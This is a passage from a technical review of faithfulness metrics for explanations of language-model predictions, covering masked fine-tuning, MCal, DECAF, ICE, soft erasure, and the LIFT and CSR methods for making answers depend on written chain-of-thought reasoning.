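Counterfactual training uses only four masking rates. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2024) extends it to every rate. In each training batch, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar leave half of the texts intact. For each of the others, they draw a masking rate at random between 0 and 100 per cent and mask about that share of the tokens. RoBERTa's original training includes masking, but at a much lower rate, and ordinary fine-tuning can erase what a model learned about the mask token.

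Masked fine-tuning did not lower average performance on intact texts across 16 datasets, though a few training runs were unstable. When every token was masked, models with masked fine-tuning did about as well as one that always guesses the most common class. Models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse, so a fully masked text pushed them towards wrong answers.

Madsen and colleagues also check whether masked texts are in-distribution, or similar to what the model saw in training. Training on random masks doesn't guarantee this, because an explanation chooses its masks systematically. They use a statistical test called MaSF, which records the model's internal activity on randomly masked validation texts, then measures how unusual its activity is on test texts masked according to an explanation. Only the models with masked fine-tuning passed consistently. Passing can't prove that the texts are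 in-distribution, as they acknowledge, and a model can still make a poor prediction when its internal activity is familiar.

To score an attribution method, they mask the 10 per cent of tokens it ranks as most important, recalculate importance on the masked text, mask another 10 per cent and continue until every token is masked. They count the method as faithful only if accuracy, or a similar measure, falls below its level under random masking. The curves of performance against the share of tokens masked come from the same model in both cases, so a general sensitivity to masks lowers both. A summary score divides the area between the curves by the area that would result if performance dropped at once to its fully masked level.

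On SST-2, this score was 40 per cent for the gradient method and 45 per cent for Integrated Gradients. It was −12 per cent for one version of "input times gradient", which therefore failed the test. A beam search for the most damaging order scored 187 per cent. Scores above 100 are possible because a method can mask the words that support the correct answer and leave those that oppose it, which makes the model do worse than it would with every word masked.

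Madsen and colleagues claim that masked fine-tuning also makes explanations more faithful. This is plausible for methods that identify important words by masking them, since the fine-tuned model responds meaningfully to masks. But they did not score the same methods on ordinary models, because they consider the test invalid there. Their main evidence is that gradient-based methods scored higher in their test than under Recursive ROAR (40 against 26 per cent for the gradient method on SST-2). The two tests also used different models and procedures, and Madsen and colleagues note that Recursive ROAR leaks the correct label. If an explanation depends on the label, a retrained classifier can infer the label from the positions of the masks, much as L2X encoded a digit in the position of one pixel.

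### MCal: correcting the outputs of a frozen model

MCal, the method that Sridhar and colleagues propose for missingness bias, needs no retraining. It leaves the classifier as it is and adjusts only its outputs. If z is the list of scores that the classifier gives to the classes before converting them to probabilities, the corrected scores are:

corrected scores = Wz + b

W is a grid of weights and b is a list of offsets. For the four classes of brain scan, they contain 20 numbers in total. The researchers choose these numbers to minimize the average of −log p. Here p is the corrected probability, given a masked input, of the class that the classifier predicted for the intact input. This problem is convex, so ordinary optimization can find the best linear correction, which took at most five seconds in their tests.

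They tested MCal on eight medical datasets of images, text and tables. It usually reduced missingness bias more than retraining on masked inputs did, although retraining worked best on the brain scans. On one tabular dataset, MCal lowered the bias from 0.10 to 0.00002, while retraining lowered it to about 0.006. MCal did not reduce accuracy on intact inputs. These results use a separate correction for each masking rate. A single correction for all rates typically did worse than retraining.

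The bias figures are based only on class totals, so a correction could restore the right number of "tumour" predictions without assigning them to the right scans. This is less of a concern because the researchers found that MCal also improved accuracy on masked inputs.

On the brain scans, MCal improved the sufficiency of LIME and SHAP explanations and lowered "sensitivity". Sridhar and colleagues present the drop in sensitivity as a gain in robustness, but they note that sensitivity has the same formula as comprehensiveness. In an ERASER evaluation, the same drop would therefore count as a loss of faithfulness.

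The same correction can make a model look more faithful on one of the two scores and less faithful on the other. Suppose a classifier gives "tumour" an internal score of 3, with 2.5 from the top-ranked patches and 0.5 from the rest, but masking any part of the scan subtracts 2. A correction adds the 2 back for masked scans.

| Classifier | Full scan | Without top patches | Top patches alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
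|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| After correction | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.03 |

The ranking is correct in both rows. Sufficiency improves because the important patches alone now support the prediction, but comprehensiveness falls by more than half because it no longer includes the effect of the mask.

MCal resembles the wrapper that Hsia and colleagues used to exploit the ERASER metrics, since both change the output for damaged inputs without changing the underlying classifier. But that wrapper depends on detecting which part of the input is missing, while MCal applies the same correction to all inputs with the same masking rate. If a two-class model produces a single score and the correction doesn't reverse its direction, equally masked versions of a scan keep the same order by score. Comprehensiveness can then change a lot without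 changing which of two equally long explanations scores higher on that scan.

The brain-scan result is slightly less clear-cut than the example because it comes from a single correction for all masking rates, which can also change the classifier's confidence on intact scans. Sufficiency and sensitivity are both measured from that confidence, so lowering it would reduce both scores even if the masked predictions stayed the same. Sridhar and colleagues report accuracy on intact scans but not average confidence.

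### Changed reliance and hidden dependence

Training on masked inputs could lower comprehensiveness by changing what a model relies on. A classifier that often sees reviews without the word "great" will learn to use "liked" as a backup. This could turn a model like the earlier AND model into one like the OR model, which has much lower comprehensiveness. Some of the drop that Hase and colleagues found may therefore reflect a real change in how their classifiers combine evidence.

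Such a change would be an improvement if the developer wants predictions that stay stable when words are missing. But it could also hide a word's influence, because masking one of two redundant words has little effect even if the classifier uses both when given the full review. Recalculating importance after each deletion helps, but it tests an attribution method on a series of increasingly damaged texts, whereas a user usually sees one explanation of one intact text.

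High accuracy on intact texts doesn't show which words a classifier uses, because two equally accurate classifiers can use different ones. The test proposed above for UNIREX, replacing the important words with neutral wording, would help here too, but none of these studies reports it.

MCal largely avoids the objection because its underlying classifier is frozen, so it extracts the same evidence from a scan before and after the correction. The lower sensitivity on brain scans is therefore the most direct evidence here that comprehensiveness partly measures a model's reaction to masks, though the doubt about confidence still applies.

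A related worry is that masked training keeps the original label even when the words that justified it are missing. Hase and colleagues reply that a well-trained model should learn to weigh the remaining evidence and allow for the missing words, which should make it less certain of the original label. Madsen and colleagues' results on fully masked texts fit this reply, since their models did about as well as guessing the most common class.

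### A prompt with a mask token

Using a mask token in training does not by itself prepare a model for deletion. *Behind the [MASK]* (Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde, 2026) compared three BERT classifiers that detect dementia from speech transcripts. One of them, DAPF, adds the sentence "Patient has diagnosis [MASK]" to the transcript and predicts the missing word. The other two use a standard classification layer. One of these reads only the transcript, while the other also reads DAPF's added sentence, to separate the effect of the wording from that of the training objective. All three used the same data and training settings.

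The researchers used Integrated Gradients to rank words by how strongly they were linked to a prediction of dementia. In this study, Deletion is the fall in the probability of dementia after masking the top-ranked words, and Insertion is the rise after restoring them. Higher scores are better for both. The table gives the results for 5, 20 and 50 per cent of the words, averaged over five training runs.

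| Classifier | Accuracy | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPF | 82.9 | 0.01, 0.01, −0.03 | −0.02, −0.04, −0.09 |
| Standard | 80.8 | 0.03, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.04, 0.08, 0.12 |
| Standard, with added sentence | 80.8 | 0.03, 0.04, 0.03 | 0.03, 0.08, 0.12 |

The most accurate classifier had the worst erasure scores. The differences in Deletion are small compared with the variation between runs, but the differences in Insertion are clearer, particularly at 50 per cent. The third classifier behaved like the second, so the added wording alone cannot explain DAPF's results. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde conclude that DAPF's word-level explanations are less faithful.

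The Insertion results, however, are hard to interpret. The paper defines Insertion as masking the selected words and then restoring them, which would reproduce the original transcript and make Insertion equal to Deletion. The two scores differ, so the tests probably started from a more heavily masked transcript. If so, Insertion also depends on how each classifier reacts to text that is mostly masks.

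That reaction could be unusual in DAPF, which learned to treat a mask token as the place where the diagnosis belongs. If the evaluators hid words with the same token, they added more of these blanks to the transcript. DAPF was trained on complete transcripts with only the diagnosis missing, so its training didn't teach it to ignore other blanks. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde warn that heavy masking may produce unfamiliar inputs, but they report no random-order scores, which would show how large the effect is.

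There is also some evidence that DAPF's explanations are themselves unreliable. Of 20 words with strong Integrated Gradients scores, SHAP agreed on the direction of the word's influence for only 11, about what chance would produce. But the researchers didn't run this check on the other two classifiers, and the test set contained just 48 transcripts.

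## Metrics that isolate fragility or subtract random deletion

An evaluator can add a random-order control to an ordinary erasure score, but three newer methods change the test. DECAF sorts a model's reactions to partly hidden inputs by whether those reactions persist when the inputs are complete. ICE counts how often an explanation outperforms a random choice of words. Soft erasure damages every word in proportion to its importance instead of deleting a few words outright.

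### How DECAF sorts responses

Lei You designed DECAF to compare two inputs that differ in one factor, such as two pictures of the same boat against different backgrounds. The evaluator starts both from the same uninformative state, such as a blurred image, and reveals them in matching steps. At each step t, the evaluator records the difference between the model's scores for the two inputs:

r(t) = q(first input at step t) − q(second input at step t)

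Here q is any score that the model returns, such as the probability of "boat". The difference between the complete inputs, d, is the final effect of the factor. The evaluator also picks a threshold ε, below which a final effect counts as negligible. Each response then falls into one of three classes:

- Evidence: |d| is at least ε, and r(t) has the same sign as d.
- Contradiction: |d| is at least ε, and r(t) has the opposite sign.
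- Fragility: |d| is below ε.

E, C and F are the sizes of the responses in each class, averaged over all steps and pairs. They sum to the average size of all responses.

The table works through three pairs with four equally weighted steps and a threshold of 0.02.

| What the background does | r(t) at 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent revealed | E | C | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps throughout | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
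| Hurts at first, then helps | −0.40, −0.30, −0.20, 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.225 | 0 |
| Matters only while the picture is incomplete | 0.30, 0.40, 0.29, 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The average response is 0.25 for every pair, so a metric that recorded only the size of this average would score them all the same. You proves that no other split satisfies three conditions: the parts add up to the total, only pairs with a negligible final effect produce fragility, and the sign of the final effect separates evidence from contradiction. The proof assumes a threshold and does not justify having one.

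### Models trained to be fragile

To test the fragility component, Lei You trained 18 networks to recognize the shape of an object in computer-generated scenes. Floor colour was irrelevant to the task. Six "fragile" networks learned to react to floor colour when the image was only partly revealed, while still classifying complete images correctly. Six "robust" networks learned to ignore floor colour in partly revealed images, and six "neutral" networks trained only on complete images. Each group included three networks of each of two architectures.

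The next test changed the floor colour in partly revealed images that were not used in training and measured how often the prediction changed. F ranked the three kinds of training in the expected order, including under several other ways of hiding the image. The paper describes the match between F and the rate of changed predictions as close, but gives no correlation for this experiment.

It does give one for a similar experiment on tabular data, with 45 classifiers that included linear models, decision trees and neural networks. F had a rank correlation of 0.974 with the rate of changed predictions, compared with 0.588 for the total response. The high correlation for F is less surprising because the rate of changed predictions was also measured on pairs with a negligible final effect, after a change of context like the one DECAF uses. A simpler measure of opposing responses, calculated from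 the same model runs, reached 0.965.

The tabular experiment also shows that F depends on what a model learned rather than what its training was meant to teach. Logistic regression, trained on the data designed to produce fragility, learned to use the irrelevant factor on complete inputs too. Its E was 0.299 and its F was 0.0001.

E tracks how much a model relies on a feature. Another experiment with DECAF used shape classifiers trained on scenes where wall colour usually indicated the correct answer, then reversed that relationship in the test images. Across 52 saved versions of the classifiers, the drop in accuracy had a correlation of 0.936 with E for wall colour minus E for shape. DECAF can therefore distinguish a model that depends on a feature from one that reacts to it only when the input is incomplete.

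### The ImageNet-9 audit

Lei You next applied DECAF to 72 image classifiers. Of these, 24 were existing ImageNet networks, and the other 48 were trained for the study on photographs with original, swapped or missing backgrounds. The test images came from ImageNet-9, which has nine broad classes and shows the same foreground object against different backgrounds.

For each image, You also recorded three kinds of behaviour without using DECAF:

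- Background reliance: a background from a random class changes the prediction or lowers the probability of the correct class by at least 0.20.
- Reversal: the prediction switches to the class that the new background came from.
- Hidden sensitivity: changing the background has a final effect below 0.02, but blurring, adding noise to or otherwise corrupting the background changes the prediction or shifts the probability by at least 0.20.

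You then compared cases whose total responses differed by at most 5 per cent, which gave 8,289 matched comparisons from 32 of the 72 networks. The largest of E, C and F corresponded to a behaviour that was present 96.4 per cent of the time, compared with 35.0 per cent for total response.

The gap overstates what DECAF adds. Total response is a single number that doesn't indicate which of the three behaviours is present, so it could hardly do better than guessing. The definition of hidden sensitivity also uses DECAF's 0.02 cut-off, below which E is always zero, so part of the agreement was guaranteed. A more demanding test compared cases with similar total responses and measured how well each score ranked those with a behaviour above those without it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, DECAF averaged 0.677 and total response 0.517.

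Another result doesn't fit the method as described. The paper reports that, among pairs with a final effect below 0.02, F identified hidden sensitivity with a score of 0.878, against 0.433 for total response. But F equals the total response on every such pair, so the two should have scored the same. The calculation may have included other pairs, or the total may have come from a different set of backgrounds.

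The audit also compared gradually sharpening the whole picture with uncovering it patch by patch, using the same pairs. Uncovering patches raised total response by nearly 80 per cent. Evidence barely changed and contradiction rose by a factor of about 1.8, but fragility, which You identifies as the main source of the increase, more than quadrupled.

When You ranked the networks by total response, the rankings under the two reveal methods correlated at only 0.17 for one set of backgrounds and 0.26 for the other. Rankings by evidence correlated at 0.86 and 0.77, and rankings by fragility at 0.69 and 0.71. Erasure scores also depend on the size of a model's response to damaged inputs, so a ranking of models may change if the evaluator damages the inputs differently.

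### What counts as fragility

DECAF's results depend on the threshold, the pair of inputs and the order in which they are revealed. Lei You compared the reveal methods again at thresholds of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05. Responses moved between fragility and the other two classes, but the patch method still raised total response without raising evidence. Lei You also cautions that F does not identify the cause of a response, which could be an unfamiliar input, an uncertain prediction or the model's level of confidence.

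DECAF can class evidence as fragility simply because the classifier is confident. Suppose a feature raises a classifier's internal score from 5 to 6 on the complete input, and from 2.5 to 3 when half the input is visible. The logistic function turns these scores into probabilities of 0.993 and 0.998 for the complete input, and 0.924 and 0.953 for the half-visible one. The feature's effect on the complete input is only 0.004, so DECAF classes its effect of 0.028 on the half-visible input as fragility, although the feature supplies a sixth of the score in both cases. If q were the internal score instead of the probability, DECAF would class that effect as evidence.

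Redundant features cause a similar problem. In the earlier OR model, deleting x₁ from the complete input changes nothing, because x₂ is still there. Deleting x₁ does change the output when x₂ is hidden, and DECAF classes that response as fragility. In the AND model, deleting x₁ from the complete input lowers the output by 0.7, so DECAF counts every response as evidence. DECAF therefore finds fragility for x₁ in the OR model, which has a backup, but none in the AND model, which breaks more easily.

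### Applying DECAF to a deletion curve

An ordinary deletion curve follows a single input, but DECAF also requires a matching curve for a second input that differs from the first in one feature at every step. The evaluator must also choose a starting state, an order for revealing the features and a threshold.

Testing K features at T steps takes T × (1 + K) runs of the model, because all the pairs can share the original input's curve. An image divided into 16 patches and revealed in nine steps takes 153 runs, compared with 17 for a curve that deletes the patches one at a time.

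The second input is harder to choose. Lei You allows the evaluator to create it by removing the feature, but then any reaction to the removal itself affects the result. Suppose a classifier loses confidence whenever part of its input is masked. At the intermediate steps both inputs are partly hidden, so much of that loss cancels out. At the last step only the second input has a mask, so the loss looks like a real final effect and DECAF would class it as evidence. Replacing the feature with something natural and neutral avoids this.

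You used DECAF with removed or replaced parts to rank image features by E. On ImageNet photographs, the ranking had an average correlation of 0.379 with the true effects of deleting single patches. Ranking by the final effect alone reached 0.371, so the intermediate steps added little. They helped more on pictures of artificial birds (0.406 against 0.324), where the evaluation altered body parts in a different way from the one used to build the pairs. That gain came from two of the three networks, and the third did slightly worse.

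### ICE and random words

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compare every explanation with random choices of the same number of words. They keep the 20 per cent of tokens that the explanation ranks highest, remove or replace the rest, and calculate how much of the prediction survives:

score retention = [s(kept words) − s(empty input)] / [s(full text) − s(empty input)]

Here s is the model's score for its prediction. Retention is sufficiency rescaled using the score for an empty input, as Carton and colleagues did. In Basu and Chakraborty's example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78. The score is 0.72 for "gorgeous" and "seductive" alone and 0.50 for an empty input, so retention is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79.

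The evaluator then repeats the calculation for 50 random sets of words. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats. If it beats 46 of them, the win rate is 92 per cent. The p-value, which estimates how often a random set would do at least as well, is:

p = (1 + number of random sets that do at least as well) / (number of random sets + 1)

In the example, p is 5/51, or about 0.10. A win rate of 92 per cent on one text would therefore not be significant at the usual 0.05 level.

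ICE also corrects for testing many texts at once, and this correction can hide real successes. In tests on BERT, Basu and Chakraborty used 100 random sets, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/101. If the correction covered all 500 texts in a dataset, at least 50 of them would have had to reach that minimum before any counted as significant. This may explain why most combinations of dataset and attribution method had a significance rate of exactly zero.

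### Disagreement between removal methods

Basu and Chakraborty repeated the main test with two removal methods. Deletion removes the words the explanation did not select. Retrieval infill replaces them with passages from other texts in the same dataset, after filtering out words that give away the answer. They tested seven language models with 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters. The table gives some percentage win rates for explanations based on attention.

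| Model and dataset | Deletion | Retrieval infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI (sentence relations) | 86.4 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3.1, IMDB (film reviews) | 52.5 | 75.3 |
| Llama 3.2, IMDB | 71.3 | 91.8 |
| DeepSeek, SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 62.2 | 53.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | 77.3 | 77.5 |

The largest gap, 44 points for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, moved that model from first to last among the seven. Within that model, attention slightly outperformed the gradient method under deletion (86.4 to 83.7) but did far worse with retrieval infill (42.6 to 83.4). The choice of removal method can therefore change how explanation methods rank even when the model is fixed.

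Such reversals were not typical. On the three datasets of short texts, the median difference for attention was 1.7 points in favour of deletion. Basu and Chakraborty call an explanation at least weakly faithful if its win rate is 55 per cent or more. By that standard, 5 of the 28 attention results switched category when the removal method changed.

They recommend reporting both results and treating a disagreement as uncertainty about the explanation. This is sensible because deletion leaves a fragment, while retrieval infill adds words that may carry their own sentiment. Agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone, but both methods discard four fifths of the original text and could mislead in the same direction.

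### Explanations that lost to random words

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven models on four English datasets with two attribution methods, which gave 56 settings. Under deletion, 18 settings had a win rate below 50 per cent, which they call "anti-faithful". Of these, 14 used the gradient method and four used attention. On Llama 3.1, the gradient method selected the word "a" from the phrase about the "gorgeous, witty, seductive" film, and every random choice did better.

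Some of the 18 are weak cases. Nine had win rates between 45 and 50 per cent, and the confidence intervals that Basu and Chakraborty report extend up to 5.5 points either way. ICE also counts ties as losses for the explanation. In a five-word text it keeps one word, and a random choice picks the same word one time in five, so even a randomly chosen explanation would win only about 40 per cent of the time. The clearest failures are well below that, such as 29.5 per cent for the gradient method with GPT-2 on e-SNLI.

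In a separate test of different prompts, however, GPT-2's accuracy on e-SNLI was between 31 and 34 per cent, no better than guessing among three answers. The gradient method's win rate ranged from 14.7 to 68.6 per cent depending on the prompt. An explanation can be faithful to a model that guesses, but an evaluator would learn little from it about explanations of models that can do the task.

Ties might also explain the result of a small test with mask tokens. For GPT-2 on SST-2, the win rate for attention was 59.8 per cent under deletion but about 13 per cent when masks replaced the unselected words. Basu and Chakraborty attribute the drop to meaningless outputs, since GPT-2 never learned to use masks. If the model gave nearly the same answer to every masked text, most comparisons would be ties or near-ties, and a low win rate would not be evidence about the explanation.

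### Soft erasure

Erasure metrics normally treat each word as either present or absent. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* replaces this with soft erasure, which acts on the list of numbers that represents each word inside the model. If a word has an importance score of a, between 0 and 1, the evaluator sets some of those numbers to zero at random:

- Soft comprehensiveness keeps each number with probability 1 − a, so important words lose most of their content.
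- Soft sufficiency keeps each number with probability a, so unimportant words lose most of theirs.

If "great" has a score of 0.8, soft comprehensiveness erases about 80 per cent of its numbers and soft sufficiency erases about 20 per cent. The evaluator then applies the ordinary formulas, rescaled so that higher is better for both scores. Soft erasure uses the whole explanation and needs no cut-off for how many words to remove. The paper also argues that it keeps inputs closer to what the model saw in training. That is plausible, but a word with most of its numbers set to zero is also unfamiliar to the model.

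The paper tested the new metrics by measuring how often each one gave a real explanation a better score than a random one. Chance would be 0.5.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, ordinary and soft | Sufficiency, ordinary and soft |
|---|---|---|
| SST (film-review sentences) | 0.409, 0.431 | 0.384, 0.467 |
| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | 0.315, 0.628 | 0.344, 0.560 |
| AG News | 0.416, 0.649 | 0.385, 0.294 |
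| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.434, 0.406 | 0.282, 0.527 |
| Average | 0.394, 0.529 | 0.349, 0.462 |

Soft erasure improved on ordinary erasure in six of the eight comparisons, but its averages are close to chance. Under ordinary erasure, the random explanation scored as well as or better than the real one more than half the time. Ties may be common, because both metrics ignore any rise in confidence after erasure. The test assumes that real attribution methods are more faithful than random ones, which the ICE results show is not always true.

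A more serious problem is that soft erasure depends on the size of the importance scores as well as their order. Suppose an explanation gives every word a score of 1. Soft comprehensiveness then erases everything and soft sufficiency erases nothing, so both scores are perfect although the explanation does not distinguish between words. An evaluator would have to fix the total or average importance to prevent this.

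One of the paper's examples, a news article, may show the effect. Integrated Gradients gave all the words similar importance. Ordinary comprehensiveness was about the same for that explanation (0.186) and a random one (0.194), but soft comprehensiveness was 0.997 for Integrated Gradients and 0.003 for the random one. The paper suggests that soft erasure gave credit to an explanation that correctly spread importance over the whole text. The gap could also arise because the two explanations' importance scores differed in size.

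### Comparing models with soft and ordinary erasure

*Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (Zhao and Aletras, 2024) uses both kinds of erasure to compare models. It divides each score by the score for random importance values on the same model, so a result above 1 is better than random.

On three French datasets, ordinary comprehensiveness averaged 1.510 for a French version of RoBERTa and 1.055 for XLM-R, a multilingual model. With soft erasure, the scores were 1.095 and 1.099. The French model's explanations therefore look much more faithful than XLM-R's under ordinary erasure, but about equally faithful under soft erasure.

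Zhao and Aletras trace much of the gap to how the models split words into tokens. XLM-R tends to split words into more pieces, so deleting the top 10 per cent of tokens may leave parts of important words behind. When they gave XLM-R the French model's tokenizer, its ordinary comprehensiveness rose from 1.055 to 1.370, about two thirds of the way to the French model's score. The change also required new word representations and new training, so the tokenizer may not account for the whole rise.

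The soft scores are all close to 1, but this does not show that the two models' explanations are equally faithful, because the metric may be too weak to detect a difference. Dividing by the random score also limits how high a fragile model can score. If random deletion produces a comprehensiveness of 0.8, even a perfect explanation cannot score above 1/0.8, or 1.25.

### A fragile model and a concentrated one

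Two simple models of a ten-word review show how the methods differ. The fragile model outputs 1 only for the complete text, like the earlier four-feature example. The concentrated model outputs 1 if the word "great" is present and 0 otherwise. The explanations correctly identify all ten words as equally important to the fragile model and only "great" as important to the concentrated one. Ordinary comprehensiveness and ICE use the top two words. DECAF reveals one word at a time in random order, and soft erasure treats a partly erased word as missing for the fragile model.

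| Measure | Fragile model | Concentrated model |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 1 | 1 |
| Comprehensiveness minus random deletion | 0 | 0.8 |
| ICE win rate | 0 per cent | 80 per cent |
| DECAF, comparing with a deleted word | E = 0.10 for each word | E = 0.55 for "great" |
| DECAF, comparing with a neutral word | No response | E = 0.55 for "great" |
| Soft comprehensiveness, soft sufficiency | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

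Soft comprehensiveness, like the ordinary score, cannot distinguish the two models, but soft sufficiency can. ICE gives the fragile model a win rate of zero because every choice of two words produces the same output, so all the comparisons are ties. An evaluator could mistake this zero for evidence of a bad explanation, although ties provide no evidence about the explanation's quality.

DECAF measures no fragility in either model. A neutral replacement damages both versions of the text equally at every intermediate step, so the fragile model's collapse cancels out. DECAF can detect a model that reacts to a particular feature only in incomplete inputs, but not one that fails on all incomplete inputs alike.

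ICE is the only one of these methods that can penalize concentrated reliance. One in five random word pairs contains "great" and ties with the explanation, which limits the win rate to 80 per cent. If the model summed ten words with different weights, the correct top two would beat 44 of the 45 pairs and tie only with themselves, giving a win rate of 98 per cent. That model would therefore look more faithful than the one that relies on "great", which is the opposite of the result from ordinary comprehensiveness in the earlier linear models.

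## Training language models to depend on their written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning step by step, in what is called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers test the faithfulness of this reasoning much as they test a ranking of words, by damaging the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes.

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) compares four versions of this test, which Lanham and colleagues introduced in 2023. Early answering cuts the reasoning short. Adding mistakes inserts an error and lets the model continue from there. The filler-token test replaces the reasoning with dots. In these three tests, an unchanged answer suggests that the model did not use its reasoning. Paraphrasing changes the wording but keeps the meaning, so in that test a changed answer suggests that the reasoning is unfaithful.

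Two training methods from 2025 make a model's answers more sensitive to damage in its written reasoning, much as UNIREX made answers more sensitive to missing input words. As with UNIREX, the model may have come to rely on its explanation, or its answers may just have become easier to disrupt.

### What an unchanged answer can mean

Jessie has 20 dollars and buys four packs of crayons for 2 dollars each. Asked how much money is left, a model writes "4 * 2 = 8", then "20 - 8 = 12". In *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025) change the minus sign to a plus, so the last step reads "20 + 8 = 12". A model with standard training still answers 12, and they conclude that it ignored the step. The model trained with their method answers 28, which they consider proof that it depends on its reasoning.

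But the altered step still contains the number 12. The table shows how four imaginary models would respond to this step and to a version that also changes the result.

| What the model does | Original reasoning | "20 + 8 = 12" | "20 + 8 = 28" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works from the question and ignores the reasoning | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Checks the reasoning against the question and corrects it | 12 | 12 | 12 |
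| Copies the last number in the reasoning | 12 | 12 | 28 |
| Redoes the last calculation as written | 12 | 28 | 28 |

Neither edit distinguishes a model that ignores its reasoning from one that reads it and catches the mistake. An evaluator could tell them apart by asking each model whether the altered reasoning contains an error. The answer 28 shows that the model read the plus sign, but it is wrong because Jessie cannot have more money after buying crayons than before.

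### LIFT

Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, replace one reasoning step at a time with an irrelevant fact. They take the fact from a collection of about 350,000 statements and equations, and the model rewrites it in the style of the original step. The model then continues its reasoning from the false step. The score for the step is:

score = log p(original answer, given the original reasoning) − log p(original answer, given the altered reasoning)

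A score of 2 means that the original answer has become e², or about 7.4, times less likely.

The altered texts become training data if their scores are between 0.5 and 8. In texts that score below 0.5, the model has typically ignored or corrected the false step, and texts that score above 8 are typically incoherent. The filter therefore discards examples of error correction along with examples of ignored reasoning.

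The training loss is a weighted average of the model's usual loss for predicting each token:

- The question, the steps before the false one and the false step itself have a weight of 0.
- The reasoning after the false step has a weight of w, which is the score rescaled to between 0.05 and 1.
- The final answer has a weight of η × w, where η controls the emphasis on accuracy.

A second term penalizes the model for moving too far from its original predictions.

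Swaroop and colleagues tested the method on two sets of arithmetic word problems, GSM8K and SVAMP, and on StrategyQA, whose yes/no questions require several facts. They compared each LIFT model with a version of the same model trained only on final answers. The table gives the answer-only version first.

| Model and task | Score with a replaced step | Score with truncated reasoning | Accuracy (per cent) |
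|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 1.16, 1.71 | 3.95, 5.32 | 50, 41 |
| Mistral-7B, SVAMP | 1.04, 2.01 | 2.91, 4.55 | 70, 69 |
| Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | 0.07, 0.72 | 0.21, 0.64 | 77, 84 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 0.58, 1.33 | 3.47, 4.66 | 90, 87 |
| Qwen3-8B, SVAMP | 0.54, 0.98 | 1.93, 3.95 | 97, 95 |
| Qwen3-8B, StrategyQA | 0.09, 0.45 | 0.15, 0.35 | 87, 91 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 0.59, 1.12 | 2.54, 3.87 | 90, 90 |
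| Qwen3-4B, SVAMP | 0.47, 0.91 | 1.54, 3.16 | 93, 93 |
| Qwen3-4B, StrategyQA | 0.03, 0.58 | 0.15, 0.48 | 87, 86 |

The paper reports relative gains of 48 to 1,722 per cent on the replaced-step score. Qwen3-4B gained similar amounts on StrategyQA (0.55) and GSM8K (0.53), but the first is a gain of 1,722 per cent and the second about 90 per cent, because its StrategyQA score started close to zero.

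LIFT also raised the truncation score in all nine comparisons, by about 34 to 220 per cent, although it never trains on truncated reasoning. This suggests that the models learned more than to react to irrelevant facts. But they may have become more sensitive to damage in general, including truncation. Swaroop and colleagues did not test harmless edits such as paraphrases, which would help to show whether this happened. Part of the gap could also come from the comparison models, since training on answers alone does not encourage a model to use its reasoning.

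Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change in accuracy, but Mistral-7B's fall from 50 to 41 per cent on GSM8K exceeds their margins of error. Accuracy fell much further when they removed the final answers from the training loss. Qwen3-8B's score on GSM8K then rose from 1.33 to 3.14, while its accuracy fell from 87 to 39 per cent. This trade-off is unsurprising, because the correct answer often follows reasoning that no longer leads to it, so training on that answer teaches the model to recover.

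One of the paper's examples shows how a high score can reflect fragility. The question is whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, a kind of dance music, at a funeral. It includes the information that funerals are somber and typically involve no dancing. Without LIFT, Qwen3-4B wrote four steps, and replacing any one of them had no effect. The LIFT version wrote three steps, and replacing any one made its correct answer about 20 times less likely. Because the question already contained the necessary facts, it was reasonable for the model without LIFT to keep its answer despite one irrelevant step, though Swaroop and colleagues see this as a sign that the answer was predetermined.

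### Counterfactual Sensitivity Regularization

Akter and colleagues' method, Counterfactual Sensitivity Regularization (CSR), penalizes the model if its answer stays the same after an edit like the one in the crayon problem. A small editor network chooses which operator to change, such as a plus sign or a logical connective. A checking program then confirms that the edit has made valid reasoning invalid. The loss is:

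loss = −log p(correct answer, given the original reasoning) − λ × D

D is the KL divergence between the model's answer probabilities after the original reasoning and after the altered reasoning. The researchers usually set λ, which controls the strength of the second term, to 0.5.

The loss rewards any change of answer, including a nonsensical one. Suppose the model initially gives 12 a probability of 0.98, and 28 and 57 a probability of 0.01 each. If the plus sign moves the 0.98 to 28 and leaves 0.01 on each of the others, D is about 4.45. D is the same if the 0.98 moves to 57 instead. Akter and colleagues attribute 8.7 per cent of the failures they analysed to "model brittleness", in which the edits led to degenerate outputs.

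Their main metric also counts any change in the answer. It is the percentage of correctly answered questions on which broken reasoning leads to a different answer. The table gives results for standard training first and CSR second, mainly with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. The last column is the percentage of answers that changed after a harmless edit such as a paraphrase.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Changed by broken reasoning | Changed by a harmless edit |
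|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 81.3, 80.5 | 22.4, 85.1 | Not reported |
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 78.1, 77.2 | 25.1, 84.6 | 21.8, 5.7 |
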